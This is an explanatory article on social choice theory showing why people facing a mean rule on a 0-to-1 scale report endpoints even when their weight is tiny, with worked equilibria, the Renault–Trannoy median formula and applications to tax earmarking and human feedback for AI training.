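# Exaggerated Reports under Averaging When Each Person's Influence Is Tiny

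## Averaging reports on a shared scale

Groups often have to settle on one number, such as a tax rate, a price or a thermostat setting. A common method is to ask everyone for a figure and take the average. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and more recently of computer science, studies such ways of turning many people's preferences into a single decision. Averaging is known to be vulnerable to exaggeration. A person who expects the average to be lower than they would like can raise it by reporting a higher figure than the one they want. In a group of five, this can clearly benefit them. In a group of a million, one person's figure barely moves the average, so it is less clear whether anyone has a reason to exaggerate. The question has some practical importance now that AI developers train their systems on judgements from many people at once.

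### The scale, the reports and two rules

Reports are made on a scale from 0 to 1, and these two values are its endpoints. Any scale with a lowest and a highest value can be converted to this one. On a form with one to five stars, for example, four stars becomes 0.75, because four is three quarters of the way from one to five. Each person has an ideal point, which is the result they would most like the group to reach, and submits a report, which is a number that may differ from their ideal point. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) calls the ideal point the "bliss point", and *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "target".

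The theory usually assumes that a person likes the result less and less as it moves away from their ideal point in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, an idea that goes back to Duncan Black in 1948. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give the examples of housemates setting a thermostat and a parliament setting a tax rate. They point out that a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% would be odd to have 70% as a second choice and 40% as a third. The assumption is fairly weak, since it does not determine whether someone with an ideal point of 0.45 would prefer 0.35 or 0.60, which lie on opposite sides of it. Li and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and the ideal point, so that missing by 0.2 is four times as bad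 as missing by 0.1.

Suppose five people share one AI assistant and must agree on how long its answers should be, on a scale from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). Their ideal points are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.50. Three want short answers and two want medium-length ones.

Under the mean rule, the group result is the average of the reports. If all five people report their ideal points, the reports add up to 1.25 and the result is 0.25, which we call the honest mean. Under the median rule, the result is the middle report when the reports are sorted, which here is 0.15. Neither result is simply correct, because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to the five ideal points, while the median minimizes the total distance (0.80, against 0.90 for the mean). A designer who worries most about leaving anyone far from what they want will lean towards the mean.

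A person's weight is the share of the average that their report makes up. When n people count equally, each has a weight of 1/n, so each person in the group of five has a weight of one fifth. Weight also measures influence, because raising a report by some amount raises the average by that amount times the person's weight. If one of the five raises their report by 0.10, the average rises by 0.02.

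Weights need not be equal. If the person at 0.50 counted twice, the result would rise from 0.25 to about 0.29. Li and colleagues also allow a fixed term that nobody in the group controls, such as a default length set by the assistant's maker. A default of 0.50 with the same weight as one person's report would have the same effect as counting the person at 0.50 twice.

### Best response, equilibrium and strategyproofness

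In game theory, a person's best response is the report that serves them best, given what the others report. If three people with ideal points 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 all report honestly, the mean is 0.4. The first person would prefer 0.3, and can get it by reporting 0 while the other two stay honest. The third person could likewise get 0.5 by reporting 0.8. The second person's best response to two honest reports is the honest 0.4, because the mean then equals their ideal point.

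The first and third people in this example exaggerate, meaning that each reports a number further from the expected result than their own ideal point in order to pull the result their way. The word is not an accusation here. People only enter a number on the form, so they can exaggerate without saying anything false about a matter of fact.

But each person's best response depends on what the others report. Once the third person has moved to 0.8, the first person's report of 0 gives a mean of 0.4 again, not 0.3. The place where these adjustments could end is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The three honest reports are not an equilibrium, because two of the three people gain by changing theirs. An equilibrium is stable only in this limited sense and need not be good for the group. The five people choosing an answer length also have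 an equilibrium under the mean rule, though finding it takes some work.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The three-person example shows that the mean rule is not strategyproof. The median rule is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, and the group of five shows why. With honest reports, that group's median is 0.15.

The person whose ideal point is 0.05 would like a lower result, but lowering their report to 0 leaves the median at 0.15, and raising it above 0.15 can only push the median up. The person at 0.45 would like a higher result, but a report of 1 also leaves the median at 0.15, and a report below 0.15 lowers it, to 0.10 if they report 0. The person at 0.15 already has their ideal result and no reason to change their report. The same reasoning holds whether or not the other people report honestly: when someone departs from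 their own honest report, the median either stays the same or moves away from that person's ideal point.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that when a group has three or more options and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting (setting aside rules under which some options can never win). Single-peaked preferences offer a way around that theorem because they exclude most of the orderings that create the problem. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes the strategyproof rules that are possible for such preferences when people report only their ideal points. Every strategyproof rule that treats people alike and never chooses a result that everybody would want to change takes the median of the reported ideal points and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots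 than people.

A designer can use the fixed ballots to shift the result without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Adding two fixed ballots at 1 to the five honest reports would move the median from 0.15 to 0.45. No choice of fixed ballots turns the median rule into the mean rule.

### Why averages are so common

Li and colleagues argue that people who still use averaging often know about the problem of exaggerated reports and accept it for the sake of other advantages.

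One advantage of the mean rule is that any change in any report shifts the result. Under the median rule, the person at 0.50 could move all the way to 1 without changing the assistant's setting. When reports are honest but error-prone estimates of some quantity, averaging also helps because the errors partly cancel. Li and colleagues note that in economic forecasting a simple average often does better than more complicated ways of combining predictions.

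The mean also reflects strength of opinion. Suppose the two people who want longer answers change their preferences from 0.45 and 0.50 to 0.90 and 1. The mean of honest reports rises from 0.25 to 0.44, while the median stays at 0.15. Renault and Trannoy formalize this difference as the principle that if two people of equal weight change their minds by the same amount in opposite directions, the result should not change. The equal-weight mean is the only rule that satisfies this principle and also gives a unanimous group what it wants.

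A rival principle, which leads to the median, holds that adding one person at 0 and one person at 1 should change nothing, since they offset each other. In the group of five, adding them leaves the median at 0.15 but raises the mean to about 0.32. Renault and Trannoy show that no rule that respects unanimity can satisfy both principles, so a designer has to pick one. Someone who thinks a strongly held minority view should shift the outcome has a reason to prefer the mean.

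The mean is also easier to explain to the people who live under the rule, because everyone learns averages at school. It is much harder to persuade the public to accept a median with invented extra ballots, and Li and colleagues give this as one reason why the mean is still used.

In theory, the average can serve a group better than the median even when people act strategically. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, studied committees whose members hold private information and have partly shared interests. He found that the average is better for any number of members if that information is uniformly distributed (every value in its range is equally likely) and the designer chooses well which reports to allow. An off-the-shelf form with one to five stars may not meet the second condition.

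Averages of this kind turn up in many places:

- Universities average students' scores when they evaluate a course or its teacher.
- Academic journals and conferences average the scores that reviewers give to a submitted paper.
- Panels of experts in engineering risk and technology forecasting often combine their judgements by equal-weight averaging, and figure skating uses a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores first.
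- Several countries let taxpayers earmark part of their tax. In Spain, as Renault and Trannoy described the system in 2011, a person could assign as much as 0.5% of what they paid in income tax, with the Catholic Church and non-governmental organisations as the possible recipients.

Renault and Trannoy explain why the last case is also an average. When tax money has two possible uses, a taxpayer's report is the fraction of their own contribution that they send to the first use, and their weight is their share of all the tax collected. A person who pays 1,000 euros of a total of 100,000 has a weight of 0.01. The share of public money that goes to the first use is the weighted mean of everyone's reports.

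### Human feedback in AI training

AI developers gather people's judgements too, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters either score an AI system's answers, say from 1 to 5 stars or from 1 to 10 points, or make pairwise comparisons, which record only which of two answers is better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers both kinds of feedback and treats comparisons as among the simplest and most common. Human judgements are slow and costly to collect, and they are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, so developers do not ask a person about every answer. Instead, they fit a reward model, a neural network that takes in a question and an answer and predicts with a single number how good people would find that answer. For comparisons they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to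 another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of one point means a chance of about 73% that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the version they started with. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), Christiano and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2017 with agents that played Atari games and controlled robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

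Fitting one reward model to many raters' feedback is in some respects a form of averaging, though raters do not usually set a dial as the five people do. When there are many raters, each has a very small weight.

When a large group averages its reports, one person's exaggeration barely changes the result, but widespread exaggeration can change it as much as in a small group. Suppose a million people with equal weights choose the length of the assistant's answers under the mean rule, and one of them, whose ideal point is 0.45, expects a result of 0.25. By reporting 1 instead of 0.45, this person raises the result by 0.00000055, too little for anyone to notice in an answer. In the limit of an infinitely large group, a single report has no effect, so every rule that treats people alike becomes strategyproof simply because misreporting changes nothing. But if each of a million people raises their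 report by 0.2, the result rises by 0.2, just as it would in a group of five.

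## Why the best report is an endpoint even for a tiny weight

Even in a group of a million, one person's report has some effect on the average, so some reports still serve that person better than others. In a large group, the best report is almost always 0 or 1.

### Deriving the best report

The group result has two parts. The others contribute S, the sum of their reports after multiplying each by its weight. (S also includes any fixed term, such as the default answer length in the earlier example.) The person then adds their own report r, multiplied by their own weight w:

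result = S + w × r

The person wants the result to equal their ideal point t. Setting S + w × r equal to t and solving for r gives

r = (t − S) / w

If this number lies between 0 and 1, it is the best report, and the person gets exactly the result they want. If it is above 1, the best report is 1, and if it is below 0, the best report is 0. By moving their report from 0 to 1, the person can bring about any result from S to S + w and no others. If their ideal point is above that range, the nearest they can get is S + w, which takes a report of 1. This step needs only single-peaked preferences, because every result in the range is on the same side of the ideal point, so the closest one is the best. Renault and Trannoy state the rule in this form and note that other people's reports matter to a person only through their total, S.

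Suppose the others contribute 0.30 and the person's ideal point is 0.35. In a group of 100 with equal weights, w is 0.01 and the formula gives (0.35 − 0.30) / 0.01 = 5. The scale stops at 1, so the person reports 1, and the result is 0.31. An honest report of 0.35 would give 0.3035. The table shows the same person in groups of different sizes, with S held at 0.30.

| Group size | Weight | (t − S) / w | Best report | Result with an honest report | Result with the best report |
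|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.335 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.3175 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 0.3035 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50 | 1 | 0.30035 | 0.301 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.30000035 | 0.300001 |

In the group of ten, the person has a reason to hold back. A report of 1 would push the result to 0.40, overshooting their ideal point by 0.05, while an honest report would miss by only 0.015. Once the group has more than 20 members, even a report of 1 leaves the result short of the person's ideal point of 0.35. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2008), in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*, describe the same effect in a model of opinion polls by Morgan and Stocken. In small polls, the fear of overshooting keeps some biased respondents honest, but it fades as the poll grows.

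The person wants to move the result by a certain distance, here 0.05, which stays the same as the group grows. Each unit of their report moves the result less in a larger group, so the weight appears in the denominator. Rausser and colleagues explain this in terms of leverage, with people who have less leverage over the average having to exaggerate more to achieve the same shift.

With equal weights, the formula can also be written in terms of the average of the other people's reports:

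r = t + (n − 1) × (t − others' average)

The best report before the cut-off is therefore the ideal point plus the gap between that ideal point and the others' average, counted once for every other person. For the person at 0.5 in the earlier group of three, where the other two averaged 0.35, this gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.8. With 99 other people, a gap of 0.15 would call for a report almost 15 points above the ideal point, on a scale that is only one point long. An honest report is the exact solution only when the others' average already equals the person's ideal point. (People whose ideal point is 0 or 1 may also report honestly, because there is nothing beyond it for them to report.)

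A closely related formula appears in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015), where people report facts. Each member of a group holds one piece of information, and a committee averages their reports. In one example, each member of a faculty committee rates a job candidate on a different quality. Every member wants the department's recruiting effort to reflect the average of the true ratings, plus a personal bias for or against the candidate.

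Before any cut-off, the best report equals the member's true rating plus n times the bias, plus an amount that offsets the exaggeration they expect from the others. A member of a committee of five who wants the average to be 0.02 too high should add 0.10 to their rating, and another 0.06 if they expect the other four to understate their ratings by 0.06 in total. Unlike the people choosing an answer length, this member is misstating something they know.

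### When people do not know what the others will report

The derivation so far treats S as a known number. In practice, people often submit their reports at the same time and have only a rough idea of what others want. Li and colleagues model this case by assuming that each person knows everyone's weight and their own ideal point, but only the probability distributions of the others' ideal points. Each person treats all the ideal points as independent of one another.

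Suppose dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and the ideal point. Its expected value is then the squared distance from the ideal point to the expected result, plus the variance of S (the average squared deviation of S from its expected value). A person's own report changes the expected result but not the variance, so uncertainty about the others doesn't affect the choice. The best report is the same as before, with the expected value of S in place of S.

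Kawamura (2008), *Communication for Public Goods*, uses the same reasoning in a model where a decision maker asks people what level of a shared good they want. In one example, a teacher asks students how fast the lectures should be. Suppose the students' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the teacher takes every answer at face value. In a class of ten, a student whose ideal pace is 0.6 and who says so can expect a pace of 0.51. In a class of 100, the expected pace is 0.501, so the larger the class, the more this student must exaggerate to have the same influence. A student whose ideal pace is exactly 0.5 has no reason to misreport in a class of any size.

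Li and colleagues show that the best report is 0 for anyone whose ideal point is at or below the expected value of S. Above that value, the best report rises by 1/w for each unit of ideal point until it reaches 1, where it stays, so the whole rise takes place over a stretch of the scale w wide. With w = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 between two people's ideal points within that stretch becomes a difference of 0.1 between their reports.

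In the paper's example, ideal points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so by symmetry the others' expected average is 0.5. In a group of ten with equal weights, the expected value of S is then 0.45, and the best report rises from 0 to 1 as the ideal point goes from 0.45 to 0.55. Someone with an ideal point of 0.48 reports 0.3, someone at 0.52 reports 0.7, and someone at 0.60 reports 1. Only a share w of people have ideal points within that range, which is 10% in a group of ten. In a group of 100, the range is 0.495 to 0.505 and the share is 1%, so the other 99% report an endpoint. The expected number of people within the range is therefore one, whatever the size of the group.

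In this example, a person's best report is the same whether they expect the others to be honest or to exaggerate. Honest reports average 0.5 in expectation, and so do reports that follow the ramp, because upward and downward exaggeration balance out. With a lopsided distribution, exaggeration by the others can change the expected value of S and shift the whole ramp along the scale, though its slope stays at 1/w.

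If weights differ, people with more weight give interior reports over a wider range of ideal points. With evenly spread ideal points, someone whose report makes up a fifth of the average gives an interior report whenever their ideal point is between 0.40 and 0.60. Someone with a weight of 0.01 does so only between 0.495 and 0.505. If the group sets several dials at once, such as the length and formality of an assistant's answers, Li and colleagues show that the formula applies to each dial separately, provided that each has its own scale, so a person may well report 0 for length and 1 for formality.

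### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Endpoint reports also arise under preferences other than squared distance, although the ramp with slope 1/w is specific to that case. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, allow a much wider class of preferences. They assume that each further step towards higher results brings a person less benefit, or more harm, than the last, and that people with higher ideal points benefit more from any given rise. As the largest weight in the group shrinks towards zero, so does the range of ideal points at which people report something between the endpoints.

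The proof also helps explain why small weights lead to endpoint reports. Consider a person at the bottom of this middle range, who is just indifferent to a slight rise in the result. Someone with a noticeably higher ideal point would gain from that rise, so they would raise their report a little above 0. Going from 0 all the way to 1 moves the result only by w, so when w is tiny, their situation barely changes. If the first small step is worth taking, the last is worth almost as much, so they go all the way to 1. For a person with a large weight, the benefit can run out partway, so influential people sometimes choose a report between the endpoints.

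Preferences can still affect which endpoint a person chooses. Suppose someone whose ideal point is 0.35 and whose weight is tiny thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will bring the result to 0.37 and a 30% chance that they will bring it to 0.20. The expected result is 0.319, so under squared distance the person reports 1, even though this probably pushes the result the wrong way. The less likely case counts for more because the result would then be much further from what they want. If their dissatisfaction were proportional to distance, they would report 0, because the result is more likely to be too high. They have no reason to report 0.35 in either case.

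Renault and Trannoy find that uncertainty about other people's reports matters less in a large group, because chance differences between people average out. If each of a million people is equally likely to report 0 or 1, independently of the rest, the typical error in predicting the average is about 0.0005. That is 500 times the most one person can move the average, so nobody could aim at an exact value. But it is small compared with the distance between most people's ideal points and the expected average, so most people can tell whether the average will be above or below their ideal point.

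Li and colleagues' assumption of independence is less harmless. People often guess that others want much the same as they do, which brings the result they expect closer to their own ideal point and weakens their reason to exaggerate. The effect is modest unless people expect near-unanimity. If everyone in a group of 100 expects the others' reports to average halfway between 0.5 and their own ideal point, the range of ideal points that lead to an interior report is about twice as wide. With evenly spread ideal points, roughly 2% of people then give an interior report instead of 1%.

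### What a person needs to know

In a large group, then, a person only needs to know whether their ideal point lies above or below the expected result, unless the two are extremely close. The exact value of S, the number of participants and the others' ideal points hardly matter.

A person can often tell which way to exaggerate from the current result. Li and colleagues describe a process in which people take turns revising their reports after seeing the others' latest reports, without needing to know what anyone else really wants. If users of a shared assistant could revise their reports each month, those who found its answers too short would know to report a higher number. Someone who always prefers a higher result does not even need to see the current one. Li and colleagues show that the top endpoint is a best report for such a person whatever the others do.

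Under averaging, a person's leverage does not depend on what the others do, as Rausser and colleagues (2008) point out, so the person never has to consider whether their report counts. In a yes-or-no majority vote, by contrast, one ballot matters only if the others are evenly split, so a careful voter has to think about what an even split would imply.

### The size of the incentive and its direction

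Under squared distance, a person who raises their report slightly reduces their dissatisfaction by about 2 × w × (t − result) per unit of increase. The direction of the incentive depends only on whether t is above or below the result. Because the weight w is positive, even a tiny w changes only the size of the incentive, not its direction.

The gain from exaggerating does shrink quickly as the group grows. In the group of 100, reporting 1 instead of 0.35 moves the result by 0.0065 and cuts the person's dissatisfaction by about a quarter, from about 0.00216 to 0.0016. In the group of a million, it moves the result by 0.00000065 and cuts their dissatisfaction by less than 0.003 percent. If the scale measured answer lengths from 0 to 1,000 words, the result would move by 6.5 words in the smaller group and by less than a thousandth of a word in the larger one.

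The argument that even the second of these gains determines the choice assumes that exaggerating takes no extra effort and brings no penalty. Renault and Trannoy assume that voting involves no costs, and Rausser and colleagues (2015) assume that nobody penalizes misreporting. The first assumption is plausible for a rating form, because entering 1 takes as much effort as entering 0.35. A tiny weight may be a good reason not to fill in the form, but it gives someone who is already filling it in no reason to prefer an honest number.

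A drawback that applies only to misreporting can change what a person reports. Someone who feels slightly uncomfortable about exaggerating, or who fears that others will notice, may well decide not to do it just to move the result by a thousandth of a word. Rausser and colleagues accept that many people who write online reviews or evaluate teachers, perhaps most of them, do not act strategically. The formula gives the best report for someone who cares only about the result. In a very large group, people gain almost nothing by following it, so even a weak motive for honesty can outweigh the gain.

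## The equilibrium when everyone reports strategically

When everyone follows the formula for the best report, each person's exaggeration changes the total that the others respond to. Under the mean rule there is always an equilibrium, where no one gains by changing their report, and for a small group it can be found with a little arithmetic.

### At most one person reports between the endpoints

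Li and colleagues prove that if everyone has a different ideal point, then in an equilibrium at most one person reports anything other than 0 or 1. If someone does, the group result is exactly that person's ideal point.

Someone who reports a number strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.6, can move the result up or down by changing their report slightly. If the result were below their ideal point, a small increase would help them, and if it were above, a small decrease would. In an equilibrium neither change can help, so the result must equal their ideal point. Two people with different ideal points therefore cannot both report numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because the result would have to equal both ideal points.

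In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal point is above the result reports 1, and everyone whose ideal point is below it reports 0. Only someone whose ideal point equals the result can report a number in between. Li and colleagues prove this for squared distance, but their proof works for any single-peaked preferences. Renault and Trannoy (2003) had already found the same pattern in that wider setting in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*.

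That person usually exaggerates too, but stops short of the endpoint because going further would push the average past the value they want. Li and colleagues call this person the "lucky winner". They need no extra weight or skill to win, because the others' opposing reports happen to leave the average close enough for them to move it to that value.

### Two solved examples

Renault and Trannoy's analysis gives a simple way to find the equilibrium when weights are equal. The procedure starts with everyone reporting 0, then switches people to 1 one at a time, from the highest ideal point down. It stops as soon as the average is at least as high as the next person's ideal point. The equilibrium result is the lower of this average and the ideal point of the last person to switch.

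The five people choosing an answer length have ideal points of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.50. If everyone starts by reporting 0 and the person at 0.50 switches to 1, the average becomes 0.20. The person at 0.45 wants more than that and also switches, which raises the average to 0.40. The person at 0.15 wants less than 0.40, so the switching stops. In equilibrium, three people report 0, two report 1, and the result is 0.40.

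Nobody can get a better result by changing only their own report, because the two people who want longer answers already report the maximum and the three who want shorter ones already report the minimum. The mean of the honest reports was 0.25, so exaggeration has helped the two at the expense of the three.

Now suppose a group has ideal points of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90. If the person at 0.90 reports 1 and everyone else reports 0, the average is 0.20. The person at 0.35 wants a higher average, but if they also reported 1 it would be 0.40, which is too high for them. An average of 0.35 requires the five reports to add up to 1.75, so the person at 0.35 reports 0.75 while the other three still report 0.

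In this group, the people at 0.30 and 0.35 want almost the same thing, yet one reports 0 and the other 0.75. An observer who took the reports at face value would think they disagreed strongly. The result is still close to the honest mean of 0.34 because the exaggerations in the two directions nearly cancel.

### The median formula

In Renault and Trannoy's formula for equal weights, the equilibrium result is the median of the n ideal points together with the n − 1 numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n.

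With five people, the extra numbers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Listing them in order with the first group's ideal points gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80, and the middle number is 0.40. For the second group, the list is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, and the middle number is 0.35.

To see why the formula works, suppose that k people report 1 and the rest report 0, so the result is k/n. Then n − k ideal points and k − 1 of the extra numbers lie below the result, while k ideal points and n − 1 − k of the extra numbers lie above it. That makes n − 1 numbers on each side, so k/n is the median.

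Suppose instead that k people report 1, one person reports a number between 0 and 1, and the rest report 0. The average then equals that person's ideal point, which lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n. There are n − 1 − k ideal points and k extra numbers below it, and k ideal points and n − 1 − k extra numbers above it, so again there are n − 1 on each side.

The extra numbers act as the fixed ballots in Moulin's strategyproof rules. When everyone exaggerates under the mean rule, the result is the same as a median rule with evenly spaced fixed ballots would produce from honest reports. A designer could therefore apply the formula directly and ask for honest reports. Renault and Trannoy credit Moulin with suggesting the median version of their result. They also interpret the fixed ballots as shares of the population. For example, the ballot at 2/5 is the result when two of five people want 1 and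 the other three want 0.

In a very large group the extra numbers almost fill the scale, so the formula simplifies to the number y for which a share y of the people have ideal points above y. For example, if 36% of users want answers longer than 0.36, the equilibrium result is 0.36. Renault and Trannoy show that the result approaches the same number as the group grows, even when people know only the distributions from which the others' ideal points are drawn and not the ideal points themselves.

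### Unequal weights and shared ideal points

When people have different weights, the extra numbers in the formula become cumulative weights. If people are ranked from the highest ideal point to the lowest, these numbers are the first person's weight, the total weight of the first two, and so on, up to the total for everyone except the last person. The equilibrium result is the median of these numbers and the ideal points.

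Suppose the person at 0.50 in the first group counts twice, giving them a weight of one third and the others one sixth each. The cumulative weights are then about 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83, and the median of the full list is 0.45. The person at 0.50 reports 1, and the person at 0.45 gets their ideal point by reporting 0.70. Doubling one person's weight has therefore moved the result from 0.40 to another person's ideal point.

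With honest reports, a default of 0.50 with the weight of one person had the same effect as counting the person at 0.50 twice. In equilibrium the effects differ, because the default pulls the result only towards 0.50, while the extra vote is exaggerated and pulls it towards 1. With the default, the same two people report 1, and the result is about 0.42.

Renault and Trannoy point out that shifting weight between people on the same side of the result does not change the result. For example, two taxpayers who earmark their tax may both want more for schools than schools receive. If one starts to pay 1,000 euros more and the other 1,000 euros less, the split of the money stays the same, provided that their ideal points don't change.

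Shared ideal points matter only when they equal the result. Suppose the person in the second group with ideal point 0.30 instead has 0.35, so that two people share that ideal point. The result is still 0.35, and their two reports must add up to 0.75. They could report 0.75 and 0, or 0.35 (the honest report) and 0.40. Every such split is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, gives the extreme case of three people who all want the middle of the scale. They are in equilibrium whenever their reports average to the middle, whether all three report honestly or they report 0, 0.5 and 1. He treats ties between ideal points as exceptional, which is reasonable if ideal points can fall anywhere on a fine scale. Ties are more likely among people who think in round numbers.

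### Why groups cannot overturn the result

All equilibria under the mean rule have the same result, even if individual reports differ between them. Suppose a group had one equilibrium with a result of 0.3 and another with a result of 0.4. Everyone whose ideal point is above 0.3 reports 1 in the first equilibrium, so they cannot report more in the second. Everyone else has an ideal point below 0.4, so they report 0 in the second. Nobody's report is therefore higher in the second equilibrium, so its average cannot be higher either, which contradicts the assumption.

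A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from one person acting alone, but under the mean rule, people who share an aim also gain nothing by planning together. Anyone who would join a plan to lower the result must have an ideal point below it, and so already reports 0. The same reasoning applies to a plan to raise it. Game theorists call an equilibrium that withstands every such joint plan a strong Nash equilibrium. Renault and Trannoy credit the argument to Bilodeau's *Tax-Earmarking and Separate School Financing* (1994), which examines taxpayers who choose how to divide their own contributions between public goods.

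A mediator who privately advises each person what to report cannot change the outcome either. Li and colleagues show that, under squared distance, any pattern of advice that everyone would choose to follow is a random mixture of equilibria, and all the equilibria have the same outcome.

On a single scale, a group cannot make all its members better off by agreeing to stop exaggerating. If the five people choosing an answer length went back to honest reports, the result would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. The three who want short answers would be better off, but the two who want longer ones would be worse off. The equilibrium withstands every joint plan, including one in which the whole group takes part, so there is never a change that all members would prefer.

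### Adjusting one report at a time

People can reach the equilibrium without solving for it. Suppose the five people start with honest reports and take turns, from the lowest ideal point to the highest, each choosing the best response to the current reports.

| Ideal point of the person revising | New report | Group result | That person's squared distance, before and after | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
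| (honest start) | | 0.25 | | −0.1325 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0400, 0.0361 | −0.1364 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.0196, 0.0144 | −0.1416 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.0049, 0.0016 | −0.1449 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.0676, 0.0225 | −0.1900 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.0400, 0.0100 | −0.2200 |

In the first group, nobody wants to change their report after one round. The second group takes a little longer. In the first round, the person at 0.30 can still get exactly what they want by reporting 0.25. The people at 0.35 and 0.90 then raise their reports, so in the second round the person at 0.30 lowers theirs to 0. The person at 0.35 responds by raising their report from 0.60 to 0.75, after which nobody wants to change.

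The last column of the table explains why the process doesn't go round in circles. It shows a potential function, a single number for the whole group that falls whenever any one person makes a change that benefits them. Li and colleagues show that the mean rule has one under squared distance. When there is no default setting, it is

potential = result² − 2 × (sum of weight × ideal point × report over all people)

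When one person changes their report, the potential changes by exactly as much as that person's squared distance from the result. The squared distance is result² − 2 × t × result + t², where t is the person's ideal point. The first term also appears in the potential, and the last term never changes. The middle term changes only through the person's own contribution to the result, w × r, and −2 × t × w × r is that person's entry in the potential's sum. In the table, the person at 0.05 reduces their squared distance by 0.0039, and the potential falls by the same amount.

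Every self-interested revision therefore lowers the same function of everyone's reports. This function is convex, so the process cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the lowest value, and the points where it is lowest are the equilibria. To revise their report, a person needs to know only their own ideal point, their own weight and the total of the others' latest reports, because other people's aims affect them only through those reports.

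As the potential falls from −0.1325 to −0.22, the sum of the five squared distances rises from 0.175 to 0.2875, so the potential does not measure how well off the group is.

The argument also depends on people taking turns. If 100 people with equal weights and ideal points spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.40 have all just reported 0, the best response for each of them is 1. If they all switch at once, the average jumps to 1, and the best response for each becomes 0. They could swing between 0 and 1 forever, although the average would settle near 0.36 if they revised one at a time. People who revise a form every month without coordinating could overshoot like this, at least until some of them noticed the pattern and waited.

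### Several questions at once

When a group sets several dials, such as length and formality, the formula for the best report applies to each one separately. Li and colleagues show that the equilibrium can also be solved one dial at a time, provided that people may report any combination of values and that each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of their squared distances on the dials.

Suppose the five people have the ideal points of the first group for length and those of the second group for formality, matched in any order. The results are 0.40 for length and 0.35 for formality. If the person at 0.05 for length is also the one at 0.35 for formality, they report 0 for length and 0.75 for formality.

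The questions can't be treated separately when a report on one limits the reports on the others, as when each person has 100 points to divide among several uses. According to Li and colleagues, there is generally no simple formula in this case. A weaker version of the theorem still holds. If everyone's ideal point is different, all but at most one person submit a report on the edge of what the form allows, though this may only mean giving no points to one of the uses.

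With several dials, the equilibrium is also no longer protected against people coordinating their reports. Suppose two people share an assistant and have equal weights. One wants a length of 0 and a formality of 0.2, and the other wants 0.4 and 1. The equilibrium result is 0.4 for length and 0.5 for formality, and each person's total squared distance is 0.25. If both reported honestly, the result would be 0.2 for length and 0.6 for formality, and each person's total would fall to 0.20.

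So both would gain if both were honest, but each would then be tempted to exaggerate again. With a single dial, any change from the current result that helps one person hurts someone on the other side. With two dials, people can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, and exaggeration prevents this trade. The honest average never has this problem. Renault and Trannoy note that when people judge a result by its distance from their ideal point, no alternative is better for everyone than a weighted average of the ideal points.

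### From tax earmarking to other voting rules

Bilodeau's work on taxes is an early version of these results. He showed that, in a substantial class of cases, when taxpayers direct their own contributions there is a single equilibrium that no group of them would want to leave. He applied this to the financing of public and separate schools in Canada.

Gerber and Ortuno-Ortin (1998), in *Political compromise and endogenous formation of coalitions*, studied a country in which each voter backs a policy on a scale and the government adopts a compromise between the supported policies. A policy's influence grows with its support, though not necessarily in proportion, so a majority may receive extra weight. The only equilibrium that survives when voters can coordinate has two camps, one at each end of the scale, with the compromise at the ideal point that divides them. This contrasts with the familiar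 prediction that competing parties move towards the centre. Gerber and Ortuno-Ortin concede that such polarised proposals may look unrealistic, but note that the endpoints may be fairly moderate, such as average income tax rates of 10% and 60%.

Their proof assumes a continuous spread of voters, each with no influence alone. They show that it fails for three equal blocs with ideal points at 0, 1/2 and 1, which all vote honestly. The all-but-one theorem explains why. If each bloc acts as one voter with a weight of one third, the blocs at 0 and 1 can't report anything more extreme, and the middle bloc gets exactly what it wants by reporting 1/2.

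Renault and Trannoy then derived the median formula for finite groups with unequal weights. The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues adds the potential function for unequal weights and a fixed default, and also treats several dials. For a single dial, its main theorem largely restates Renault and Trannoy's result in a form that is easier to prove.

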